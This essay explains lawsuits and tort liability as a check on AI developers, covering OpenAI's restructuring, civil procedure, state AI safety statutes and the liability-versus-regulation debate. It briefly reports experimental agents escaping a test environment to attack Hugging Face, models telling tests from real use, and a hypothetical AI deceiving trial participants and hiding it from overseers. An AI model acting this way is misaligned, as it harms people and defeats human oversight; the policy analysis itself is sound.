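# Lawsuits as a Check on AI Developers

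## Who can sue an AI developer, and what a court can order

In a lawsuit against an AI developer, a founder, shareholder, injured user or state government asks a court to make the company pay for harm, stop a practice or keep a commitment. These are civil cases, and most are in the United States. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, is the most frequent defendant. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports thirteen new complaints against it in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states. Florida had already sued in June. Texas also sued in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California sued in November, so at least eleven states have cases against OpenAI.

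Holding AI developers accountable has fallen to courts partly because regulators have done so little of it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the rules that apply before a model's release "anemic" and concludes that tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) will largely govern the field until those rules are strengthened. Some people see lawsuits as the main check on AI developers, others as a supplement to regulation, and others as harmful in themselves. Much of the disagreement is about who may bring a case, what that person has to prove, and what a judge can then order.

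### OpenAI's corporate history

Most of the cases concern OpenAI, and several concern its legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose founders included Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, with its return capped at 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, he writes, other investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. The change came on October 28, 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's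 *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company at closing, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time.

### The course of a civil suit

A suit starts when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes the injury and how the defendant caused it, and requests a remedy. Federal courts can hear only certain cases, mainly those based on federal law and those between residents of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. Most of the AI cases are in state courts, where the stages are much the same but some details differ. In California, for example, a motion to dismiss is usually called a demurrer, and nine of twelve jurors can return a civil verdict, while a federal jury must normally be unanimous.

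A defendant can first try to end the case with a motion to dismiss. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service, lists the usual arguments. The court may lack authority over the case, the plaintiff may have served the papers improperly, or the complaint may describe something the law does not treat as a wrong. Or the plaintiff may lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, which in federal court requires a connection to the matter and a harm from it. A defendant can also argue that the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing the claim, has passed. The judge can rule on any of these arguments without deciding whether the company behaved well. When ruling on whether a complaint states a valid claim, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so surviving the motion does not prove them.

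In discovery, the next stage, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify under oath. Lawyers take much of the testimony in depositions, where they question witnesses outside the courtroom while a court reporter writes down every word. Discovery is the most valuable part of a lawsuit for anyone who wants to learn what an AI company knew about its own models, but it is also the most closed. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, and what the parties exchange does not automatically become part of the trial record. Judges often issue protective orders to keep the material confidential.

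After discovery, or sometimes before it ends, either side can ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The judge can grant it if the parties have no factual dispute that needs a trial and the law clearly favors one side. If the judge refuses, the case can go to a jury, or to a judge alone if both sides give up the jury. The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. The loser can appeal, but the appeals court reviews the trial record for legal errors and does not hear the witnesses again.

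The public can get information at several of these points. The complaint is normally open from the day it is filed, as are most motions and briefs, so an internal email attached to a summary judgment motion may become public unless the judge seals it. Trial exhibits and testimony come out in open court. An attorney general can also issue subpoenas (formal demands for information) before suing and then put the answers in the complaint. But the parties can settle at any time, even while the jury is deliberating, and in many settlements the terms, the payment and some of the evidence stay private.

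Very few federal civil cases reach trial. Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Of these, 60,674 ended without any court action and another 318,461 ended before the pretrial stage, together 93% of the total. Only 1,681 cases, or 0.4%, ended during or after a trial, down from 4.3% in 1990.

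The total is swollen by one catch-all category of personal injury suits. The companion table, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, includes 162,125 of these suits, 115 of which reached trial. Excluding them raises the share of cases that reached trial only to about 0.6% and lowers the share that ended before the pretrial stage only to about 90%. The figures do not separate settlements from dismissals, and they leave out state courts, so they are a rough guide to the AI cases at best. Still, they show that civil cases rarely reach trial, where an AI company's executives might have to testify.

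### Four kinds of plaintiff

A court that finds for the plaintiff has a limited set of remedies. It can declare the parties' rights without ordering anything more. It can award compensatory damages for losses such as a hospital bill or for pain and suffering, and in some cases punitive damages to punish the defendant and warn others. It can also issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary injunction before trial, which matters when a defendant's products change every few months and a verdict may be years away. Governments can also seek civil penalties, which are fines paid to the state regardless of what anyone lost, and abatement, which is an order to end a public nuisance or pay to repair it. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public.

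Which tools are available depends on who is suing.

| Plaintiff | Typical claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder or donor | Charitable trust claim: money or property given for a charitable purpose went to another use | Standing; a gift with a definite charitable purpose; a departure from that purpose; a suit within the deadline | Return of the money to the charity; an injunction that undoes a transaction; removal of officers |
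| Shareholder | Derivative suit: a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors | Ownership of shares; a good reason to bypass the board, which normally decides whether the company sues; a breach of the directors' duties, such as a bad-faith failure to monitor a central risk | Damages, which go to the company; changes in how the board works, usually through a settlement |
| Injured user, or the user's family | Products liability or negligence | An injury; a defect, a missing warning or a lack of reasonable care; a causal link between the two | Compensatory damages; sometimes punitive damages; more rarely an injunction |
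| Attorney general | Consumer protection, public nuisance, breach of an AI safety statute, misuse of charitable assets | A deceptive or unfair practice, an interference with a public right, or a breach of the statute or the charity's purpose; often no injured individual | Civil penalties; injunction; abatement; money back for consumers |

Musk's suit against OpenAI is the leading example of a founder's claim. As Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) recounts, Musk argued that he had given tens of millions of dollars on the understanding that OpenAI would keep to its founding mission, and he asked the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. An injured user could not ask for remedies like these. But a founder has difficulty showing a right to sue at all, because the law leaves the supervision of charities mainly to attorneys general.

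Users who have been harmed plainly have standing, but they have to connect the harm to something the developer did wrong. Products liability, the law that makes a maker answer for injuries caused by a defective product or a missing warning, eases this a little. Under its malfunction doctrine, a product's failure can count as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply a similar doctrine in negligence cases. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would help a great deal when any proof is in the developer's own training records. Ramakrishnan also sees gaps in what products liability covers, including models that a company uses only internally and has never sold.

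An attorney general's suit is public enforcement, in which the state acts for its people under powers that no private person has. It belongs alongside the private cases because the attorney general has to persuade the same judges, goes through the same stages and often relies on the same facts and legal theories. States also often hire private law firms for large cases, sometimes for a contingency fee, which is a share of what the case recovers. The eight state suits of October 14, 2026 were filed separately in eight courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in them and the same counsel in all eight. On the same day, the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits in San Francisco for private individuals. The attorney general differs from these plaintiffs chiefly in the choice of remedy. The title of California's filing, the California Attorney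 General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is a fair summary of what a state can ask for, and it does not include compensation for an injured person.

### Four kinds of commitment

The legal effect of breaking a promise depends on how the developer made it. A developer may have written a mission into its founding documents, published a safety framework (a policy on how it tests models and when it will hold back or stop), made public statements about safety, or agreed terms with a government. The founding documents and the agreed terms are binding on their face. A safety framework is binding only where a statute makes it so. Public statements do not ordinarily bind a company, although it can be liable if they mislead.

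The mission of a nonprofit limits what its directors may do with its assets. OpenAI's original purpose was to fund AI research and development so that the resulting technology "will benefit the public" and not serve private gain. A mission statement on a tax form has less force than a charter because it describes the purpose but doesn't set it. Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI's filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely", which earlier filings had used when describing the AI it meant to build. He argues that the omission will make it harder to hold OpenAI's two boards accountable for safety. A public benefit corporation also states its purpose in its charter, but its directors have wide discretion in weighing that purpose against profit.

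In California, safety frameworks were voluntary until January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above a set amount of computing power must write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations and requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according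 to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A third state law, in Illinois, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

These laws make a developer's safety promises binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. California's statute lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company, which can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach leaves gaps in coverage. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over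 $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the law did not cover the episode, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The penalties are also a weakness, because a million dollars is very little to a company worth hundreds of billions, unless courts count many separate violations.

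People usually can't sue a company just for failing to live up to a blog post, and courts tend to dismiss vague claims ("we take safety seriously") as puffery. But state consumer protection laws forbid businesses to deceive the public, and a specific claim about testing or monitoring can be false. The main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. California makes a similar argument about OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state's AI safety statute also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Somewhat perversely, describing its precautions more precisely makes a company easier to sue if the description is wrong.

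Terms agreed with a government look the firmest, though how firm they are depends on their form. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose and that safety comes first. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the deal, still calls the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission in its *November update*, but sees some value in the terms. It reads them as requiring the company's directors to rank the mission above shareholders' interests in safety decisions, and as giving the Foundation the power to halt a model's release. If the terms were in a consent judgment, which is a settlement entered as a court order, a judge could punish the company for breaking them. They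 are instead in a signed memorandum, so an attorney general who suspected a breach would first have to prove it in court.

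## The case for lawsuits as a main check on AI developers

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls liability the "ideal centerpiece" of AI regulation, with other policies to fill the gaps. Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), sets out the plan. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. They would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, and they would pay punitive damages for creating risks too large to insure.

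Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, also defends tort law but, unlike Weil, no longer thinks liability should come first. In a 2024 op-ed, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article argues that negligence, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, should be the main doctrine for suits over foundation models (the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT). But it concludes that lawsuits cannot remain the principal way of governing AI as dangerous capabilities emerge.

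### Making developers pay for the harm

A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. A tax suits climate change because a ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. Weil thinks AI differs in both respects. Nobody can say in advance how much risk a training run adds, so a tax would be guesswork, but when an AI system hurts someone, the victim can often identify the system and the company behind it. It therefore makes more sense to charge the company after the harm occurs.

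Liability also puts the cost of accidents on the people who know most about the risk. An agency that writes detailed safety rules has to understand models it did not build and keep the rules current. A developer that expects to pay for accidents can use what it already knows about its own models, and it has a reason to look for safety methods that no regulator has thought of. Weil concedes that only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new methods, because a company can usually satisfy a negligence standard with well-established precautions.

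Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar point about regulators in a 2024 letter opposing parts of a California safety bill. It asked lawmakers to deter harm by holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil agreed that regulators are badly placed to write the rules but thought Anthropic's alternative far too weak. Under that proposal, a developer would be liable only if a catastrophe occurred and its safety plan fell short of best practices. Yet Anthropic wrote in the same letter that best practices in AI safety are still a matter of original research, so a company could follow all of them and still release something dangerous.

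Courts can also act before legislatures do. Negligence law covers any activity that foreseeably risks injuring someone, so it applied to chatbots from the day they came out. A Florida court, for example, allowed a negligence claim to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. Fathom, an AI policy organization, describes this case but doubts that courts can set good standards this way. Courts rule only after someone has been hurt, and a jury without technical training may have to judge safety decisions a company made ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely.

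Weil accepts part of this objection. Companies respond to the liability they expect, so he wants legislatures to settle the rules early instead of waiting for judges to develop them case by case. Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) outlines such a law. It would let injured people sue frontier developers without proving carelessness, individually or in class actions, for up to six years after discovering the injury, and would bar companies from forcing claimants into private arbitration. But a plan that depends on a new statute loses much of the courts' speed advantage. Courts can already apply existing law, but it mostly lacks the strict liability and enlarged punitive damages that Weil wants.

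The last advantage is that plaintiffs are numerous and independent. A company can lobby one agency or hire its staff, but it is hard to lobby plaintiffs one by one. Ramakrishnan considers regulatory capture a serious danger in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, which is one reason to keep tort law even after regulation arrives. A developer that settles with one family still faces other families and several states. However, it can lobby Congress, which can block all of their suits with a single law. In 2005 Congress shielded gun manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes others commit with their products. In 2025 federal lawmakers proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) opposed it in *The Case for AI Liability* because it threatened to leave a vacuum.

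### When most harms go unpaid

Liability works as a price only if developers expect to pay it. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Society is $20 million better off if the developer takes it. If every harm led to a paid judgment, the precaution would save the developer $50 million in expected damages, so the developer would take it out of self-interest.

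Many victims never sue, and others run out of money before trial or cannot prove what caused their injury. If only 20% of harms lead to a paid judgment, the precaution saves the developer $10 million. A company that looks only at its own costs will not spend $30 million to save $10 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if at least 60% of harms led to payment.

A court can correct for this by multiplying the damages by five. The developer then pays nothing for four harms and five times over for the fifth, so the precaution is again worth $50 million to it. The general rule is:

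damages = harm ÷ probability of paying

If a developer has a one-in-five chance of having to pay for a $1 million injury, the award is $5 million, made up of $1 million in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. If courts applied this rule accurately, a developer would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents and skip those that cost more.

The right multiplier is hard to set because nobody counts the harms that never reach court. If a court multiplied damages by five when developers were really paying for half of all harms, the precaution in the example would be worth $125 million to the developer. The developer would then have reason to spend up to that much to prevent $50 million of harm, or to withdraw a useful product. Current law is also an obstacle, because a plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and most AI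 cases will involve neither. A careful company that escapes four suits out of five would still pay only ordinary damages in the fifth.

Bad publicity may make up some of the difference. Ramakrishnan cites research on companies in general which found that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters them more than the money they lose. In the example, the developer would take the precaution without any multiplier if it also expected to avoid more than $20 million in lost business. The deterrent effect of bad publicity somewhat favors negligence over strict liability, since a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has more reason to look for embarrassing evidence.

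### Catastrophes that no company could pay for

Multiplying damages does not help if the probability of payment is zero. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, and an even larger one might leave no working courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such scenarios. He proposes making developers pay for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where a system did limited harm but could easily have done far more.

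His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

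The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents is a real incident of roughly this kind, since the agents did limited damage by acting in ways OpenAI had not intended. A jury would have to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause much worse harm, and no one yet has a reliable method for doing that. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate when they decide how strict to be, and they make it before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the likelihood any easier to estimate.

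The punitive award in the example is also 200 times the compensation. Judges have been reluctant to allow high multiples because of the constitutional guarantee of due process. Weil thinks state courts and legislatures both have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but he admits the obstacles are formidable.

The proposal also needs near misses to be common. If there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, a $1 trillion catastrophe works out to $1 billion per near miss, which a large developer could pay. If there are only ten, the figure is $100 billion each, and developers again can't pay, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve. Weil says that if near misses are rare, a different approach might be needed, such as government approval before release.

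Developers might also prevent the small failures without reducing the large risk. For instance, a company could train a model to stop deceiving trial participants without fixing whatever would lead a more capable model to deceive its operators. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil called this a potential problem. He would make the punitive award depend heavily on how closely the harm is tied to the catastrophic risk, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. The jury would have to estimate how close that tie is, which would also be difficult.

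### Strict liability or negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most about whether a careful developer should have to pay. Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under the law, such activities are abnormally dangerous, and people who engage in them must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. He argues that courts examine too little in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court might examine how a developer tested its model but not whether the developer should have released it.

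Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could use the same reasoning to find a developer negligent for releasing a model. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's misbehavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. That supports Ramakrishnan's reading of the law, but it doesn't resolve Weil's worry, because Weil expects the developers' defense to succeed when the whole industry's precautions are inadequate.

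Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about proving causation. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. If a company skipped some safety tests, for example, the plaintiff has to show that those tests would have caught the problem. Weil thinks plaintiffs will often be unable to do this, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have relaxed this requirement before, most importantly for asbestos victims. When a careless act raises the chance of a certain kind of accident and that accident happens, some judges let the jury infer that the act caused it.

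Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it would lead developers to withhold useful things. For example, most people who ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine benefit from the answer, but the developer collects only a small part of that benefit. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the information for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize the beneficial uses. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about this answer. Nor is any government likely to subsidize each type of answer separately. For everyday uses like this one, Ramakrishnan has the better argument.

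Catastrophic risks are a harder case. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it some chance of surviving, because it might persuade a jury that it was careful. Weil's punitive damages are meant to address the same problem, since a near miss would cost the company five times as much under the riskier option. Whether they would work depends again on how often near misses happen.

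The two differ less in practice than they appear to. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let many plaintiffs reach a jury without separately proving carelessness, and Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for certain egregious failures, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide.

### What has to be true

Lawsuits can check AI developers only if someone is able to sue. Weil expects that no one could bring a tort claim over AI-driven election interference or misinformation, because the harm is spread across the whole public. In other cases, too many steps separate a developer's action from the harm for a court to hold it liable. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous product in response, the victims cannot plausibly sue Meta. Governments that use AI are often immune from suit, and a foreign developer may have no assets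 that an American court can seize.

Victims must also trace the harm to a particular developer. This is easier if the model runs on the company's own servers, which can keep a record of how people use it. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to make their models downloadable, which is the riskier way to release them. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can hold that choice against the company.

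Finally, lawsuits will change what developers do only if their expected cost is large enough to weigh against the profit from releasing a model early. Executives who underestimate their own risks will also underestimate their liability, so Weil wants insurance to be compulsory. An insurer has its own money at stake and less reason for optimism, and the developer has to pay the premium before anyone is hurt. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. Weil acknowledges that this makes the plan a hybrid of liability and advance regulation.

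## The case that lawsuits can only supplement regulation

Weil's plan needs a check before release because a lawsuit comes after the harm and plaintiffs cannot collect more than the company has. People who see lawsuits as a supplement to regulation start from the same two limits. Much of their reasoning goes back to Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two systems by four tests: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and which system costs less to run.

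Shavell thought society was mostly right to leave ordinary accidents to lawsuits and to directly regulate many serious hazards to health and the environment. A frontier AI developer is hard to classify this way because it can cause both kinds of harm.

### Knowledge, escape from suit and cost

Liability has one advantage over regulation, which is that it makes use of what companies know about their own risks. A regulator who cannot see how companies differ has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the best standard is the level of care that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. A company that expects to pay for its accidents can instead fit its precautions to its own risk. Frontier developers know things about their models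 that no outsider does, such as which safety tests the models failed.

The developer's advantage in knowledge is real but smaller than it first looks, because the developer may not know how dangerous its model is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In Shavell's model, regulation does better when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator can see. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a reason to expect this in AI: the companies keenest to release their models may be the ones that most overrate their safety. It also points out that negligence law can discourage a company from investigating a danger, because the records might later help a plaintiff.

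Whether a developer can escape suit depends on the kind of harm. When a user dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the family may have the transcripts and knows which company to sue. But when a thief uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Shavell noted that companies often escape suit for health and environmental damage, either because nobody can trace it or because each of many victims suffers only a little. AI-assisted crime has the same problem. A court can multiply damages to make up for missed cases, but only if some victims sue. This test favors liability for injuries to a developer's own users and regulation for harm to strangers.

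Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect safe and dangerous companies alike. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) applies this reasoning to very unlikely events, for which writing and enforcing rules may not be worth the expense. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation also costs less when there are fewer parties to watch. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, compared with the millions of people who drive cars, so inspecting those companies would be fairly cheap. Administrative cost therefore favors neither approach by much for frontier AI.

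### Harm larger than the company

That leaves ability to pay, which is the strongest part of the case for regulation. In Shavell's model, a company that has caused an accident expects to pay:

expected payment = chance of a lawsuit × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

A developer worth $500 billion, about what OpenAI was worth when it restructured in October 2025, can pay at most $500 billion in damages. If its model caused $5 trillion of harm, the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, even if they were certain to sue and win. If there were only an even chance that they sued, the company's expected payment would be a twentieth of the harm.

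Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of this catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce society's expected losses by $25 billion but the company's by only $2.5 billion. If the safeguard cost $10 billion, a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it. A second safeguard that halved the damage but left the chance at 1% would also be worth $25 billion to society, but it would be worth nothing to the company, because even the smaller disaster would bankrupt it. Weil concedes this point in Noema.

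A tenth is also the most the company has at stake. Its market value depends largely on investors' hopes for future profits, and much of it would disappear on the day of the catastrophe. Judges might not make the company pay everything it had left, either. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" damages unfair.

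Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, disagrees that inability to pay is the main problem. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion liability, and that OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout thinks the race for market share distorts safety decisions at least as much as inability to pay does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident.

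This is a good argument about $20 billion accidents, but the catastrophe in the example is 250 times larger. The argument also weakens the case for relying on lawsuits, because if the race makes executives pay little attention to rare losses, the prospect of a large judgment will not change their behavior much, even when the company can afford to pay it.

### What insurance changes

Insurance can replace a distant threat of bankruptcy with a yearly premium. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, it can set the premium at the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm, so every useful precaution lowers the premium. If the insurer can't see this, careful and careless developers pay the same, and full cover would leave them little reason to spend money on safety. Shavell expects companies in that position to buy only partial cover, which keeps some of their own money at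 risk but still leaves them less careful than they should be.

The record of cyber insurance suggests that AI insurers will have trouble judging how careful a developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe cyber insurers who sent companies long questionnaires that missed important technical details, then set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often got no discount. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers also worked to protect customers from lawsuits, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep an investigation's findings out of discovery. Schwarcz and Wolff expect better results for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be common enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but they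 are much less hopeful about chatbots, AI agents and catastrophes.

Insurance can also do little to close the gap between a company's assets and the harm it might cause. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. Adding that to the $500 billion in the example raises the share of the harm that victims could recover from 10% to 10.4%. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which would cover less than a quarter of the harm.

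Actual insurance coverage is far smaller. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported limit at roughly $300 million. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, so ordinary businesses that use AI may lose coverage too.

Some proposals aim to raise much more. Trout wants a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. A developer would pay investors a regular fee, and the investors would put up collateral that they could lose if a defined disaster occurred. A regulator could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a license. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a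 federal backstop, modeled on the one for nuclear power, for losses that private insurers can't absorb. All of these proposals need a government to act first, except for bonds that developers choose to issue.

Insurance can't replace liability, either. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. The comments, which don't represent the institute's own views, object to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. A developer that isn't liable to its victims has no reason to buy a policy that pays them.

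### Review before release, lawsuits afterwards

Van der Merwe and colleagues call the role of tort law in governing frontier AI "important, albeit subsidiary". If they had to choose between lawsuits and regulation, they would probably choose regulation, but they see no need to choose. Courts usually treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so the threat of a suit gives companies a second reason to obey the rule. Juries can in turn use the rule to judge what counts as reasonable care. Regulation and lawsuits already work together this way in aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production.

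Shavell's model shows why combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and liability pushes the more dangerous companies to go beyond it. The minimum can therefore be lower than under regulation alone, which spares the safer companies some needless expense. But if companies would pay very little for a harm, because they lack the assets or nobody would sue, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to set the full standard. For an AI developer, this means a modest minimum plus lawsuits for everyday injuries, and something close to regulation alone for a multitrillion-dollar catastrophe.

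*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives a detailed proposal for combining lawsuits with regulation, using medicines as the model. A drug company must submit clinical trial evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a drug. Trials miss some dangers that appear only when a larger and more varied population takes the drug. The prospect of lawsuits gives the company a reason to keep looking for these dangers after approval and to warn about them, and the FDA can use what the company finds to impose new requirements. Sharkey wants AI to go through both stages, so that a developer that had tested a model before release and filed the results could not then ignore what users later discovered.

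AI fits this scheme imperfectly because, unlike drugs, models keep being changed by their developers after approval and may detect when they are being tested. Both differences make review before release less reliable. They also strengthen the case for a second stage, since more of the dangers will appear only once people use the product.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that existing law can handle most AI cases but that courts are too slow for the rest. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is about two million messages a week, while lawsuits over such conversations take years. Models change much faster, so a verdict may concern one that the company retired long ago. On one benchmark measure of how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored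 90% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 77% three months later. Most cases also settle, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so judges get few chances to explain what the law requires of the next developer.

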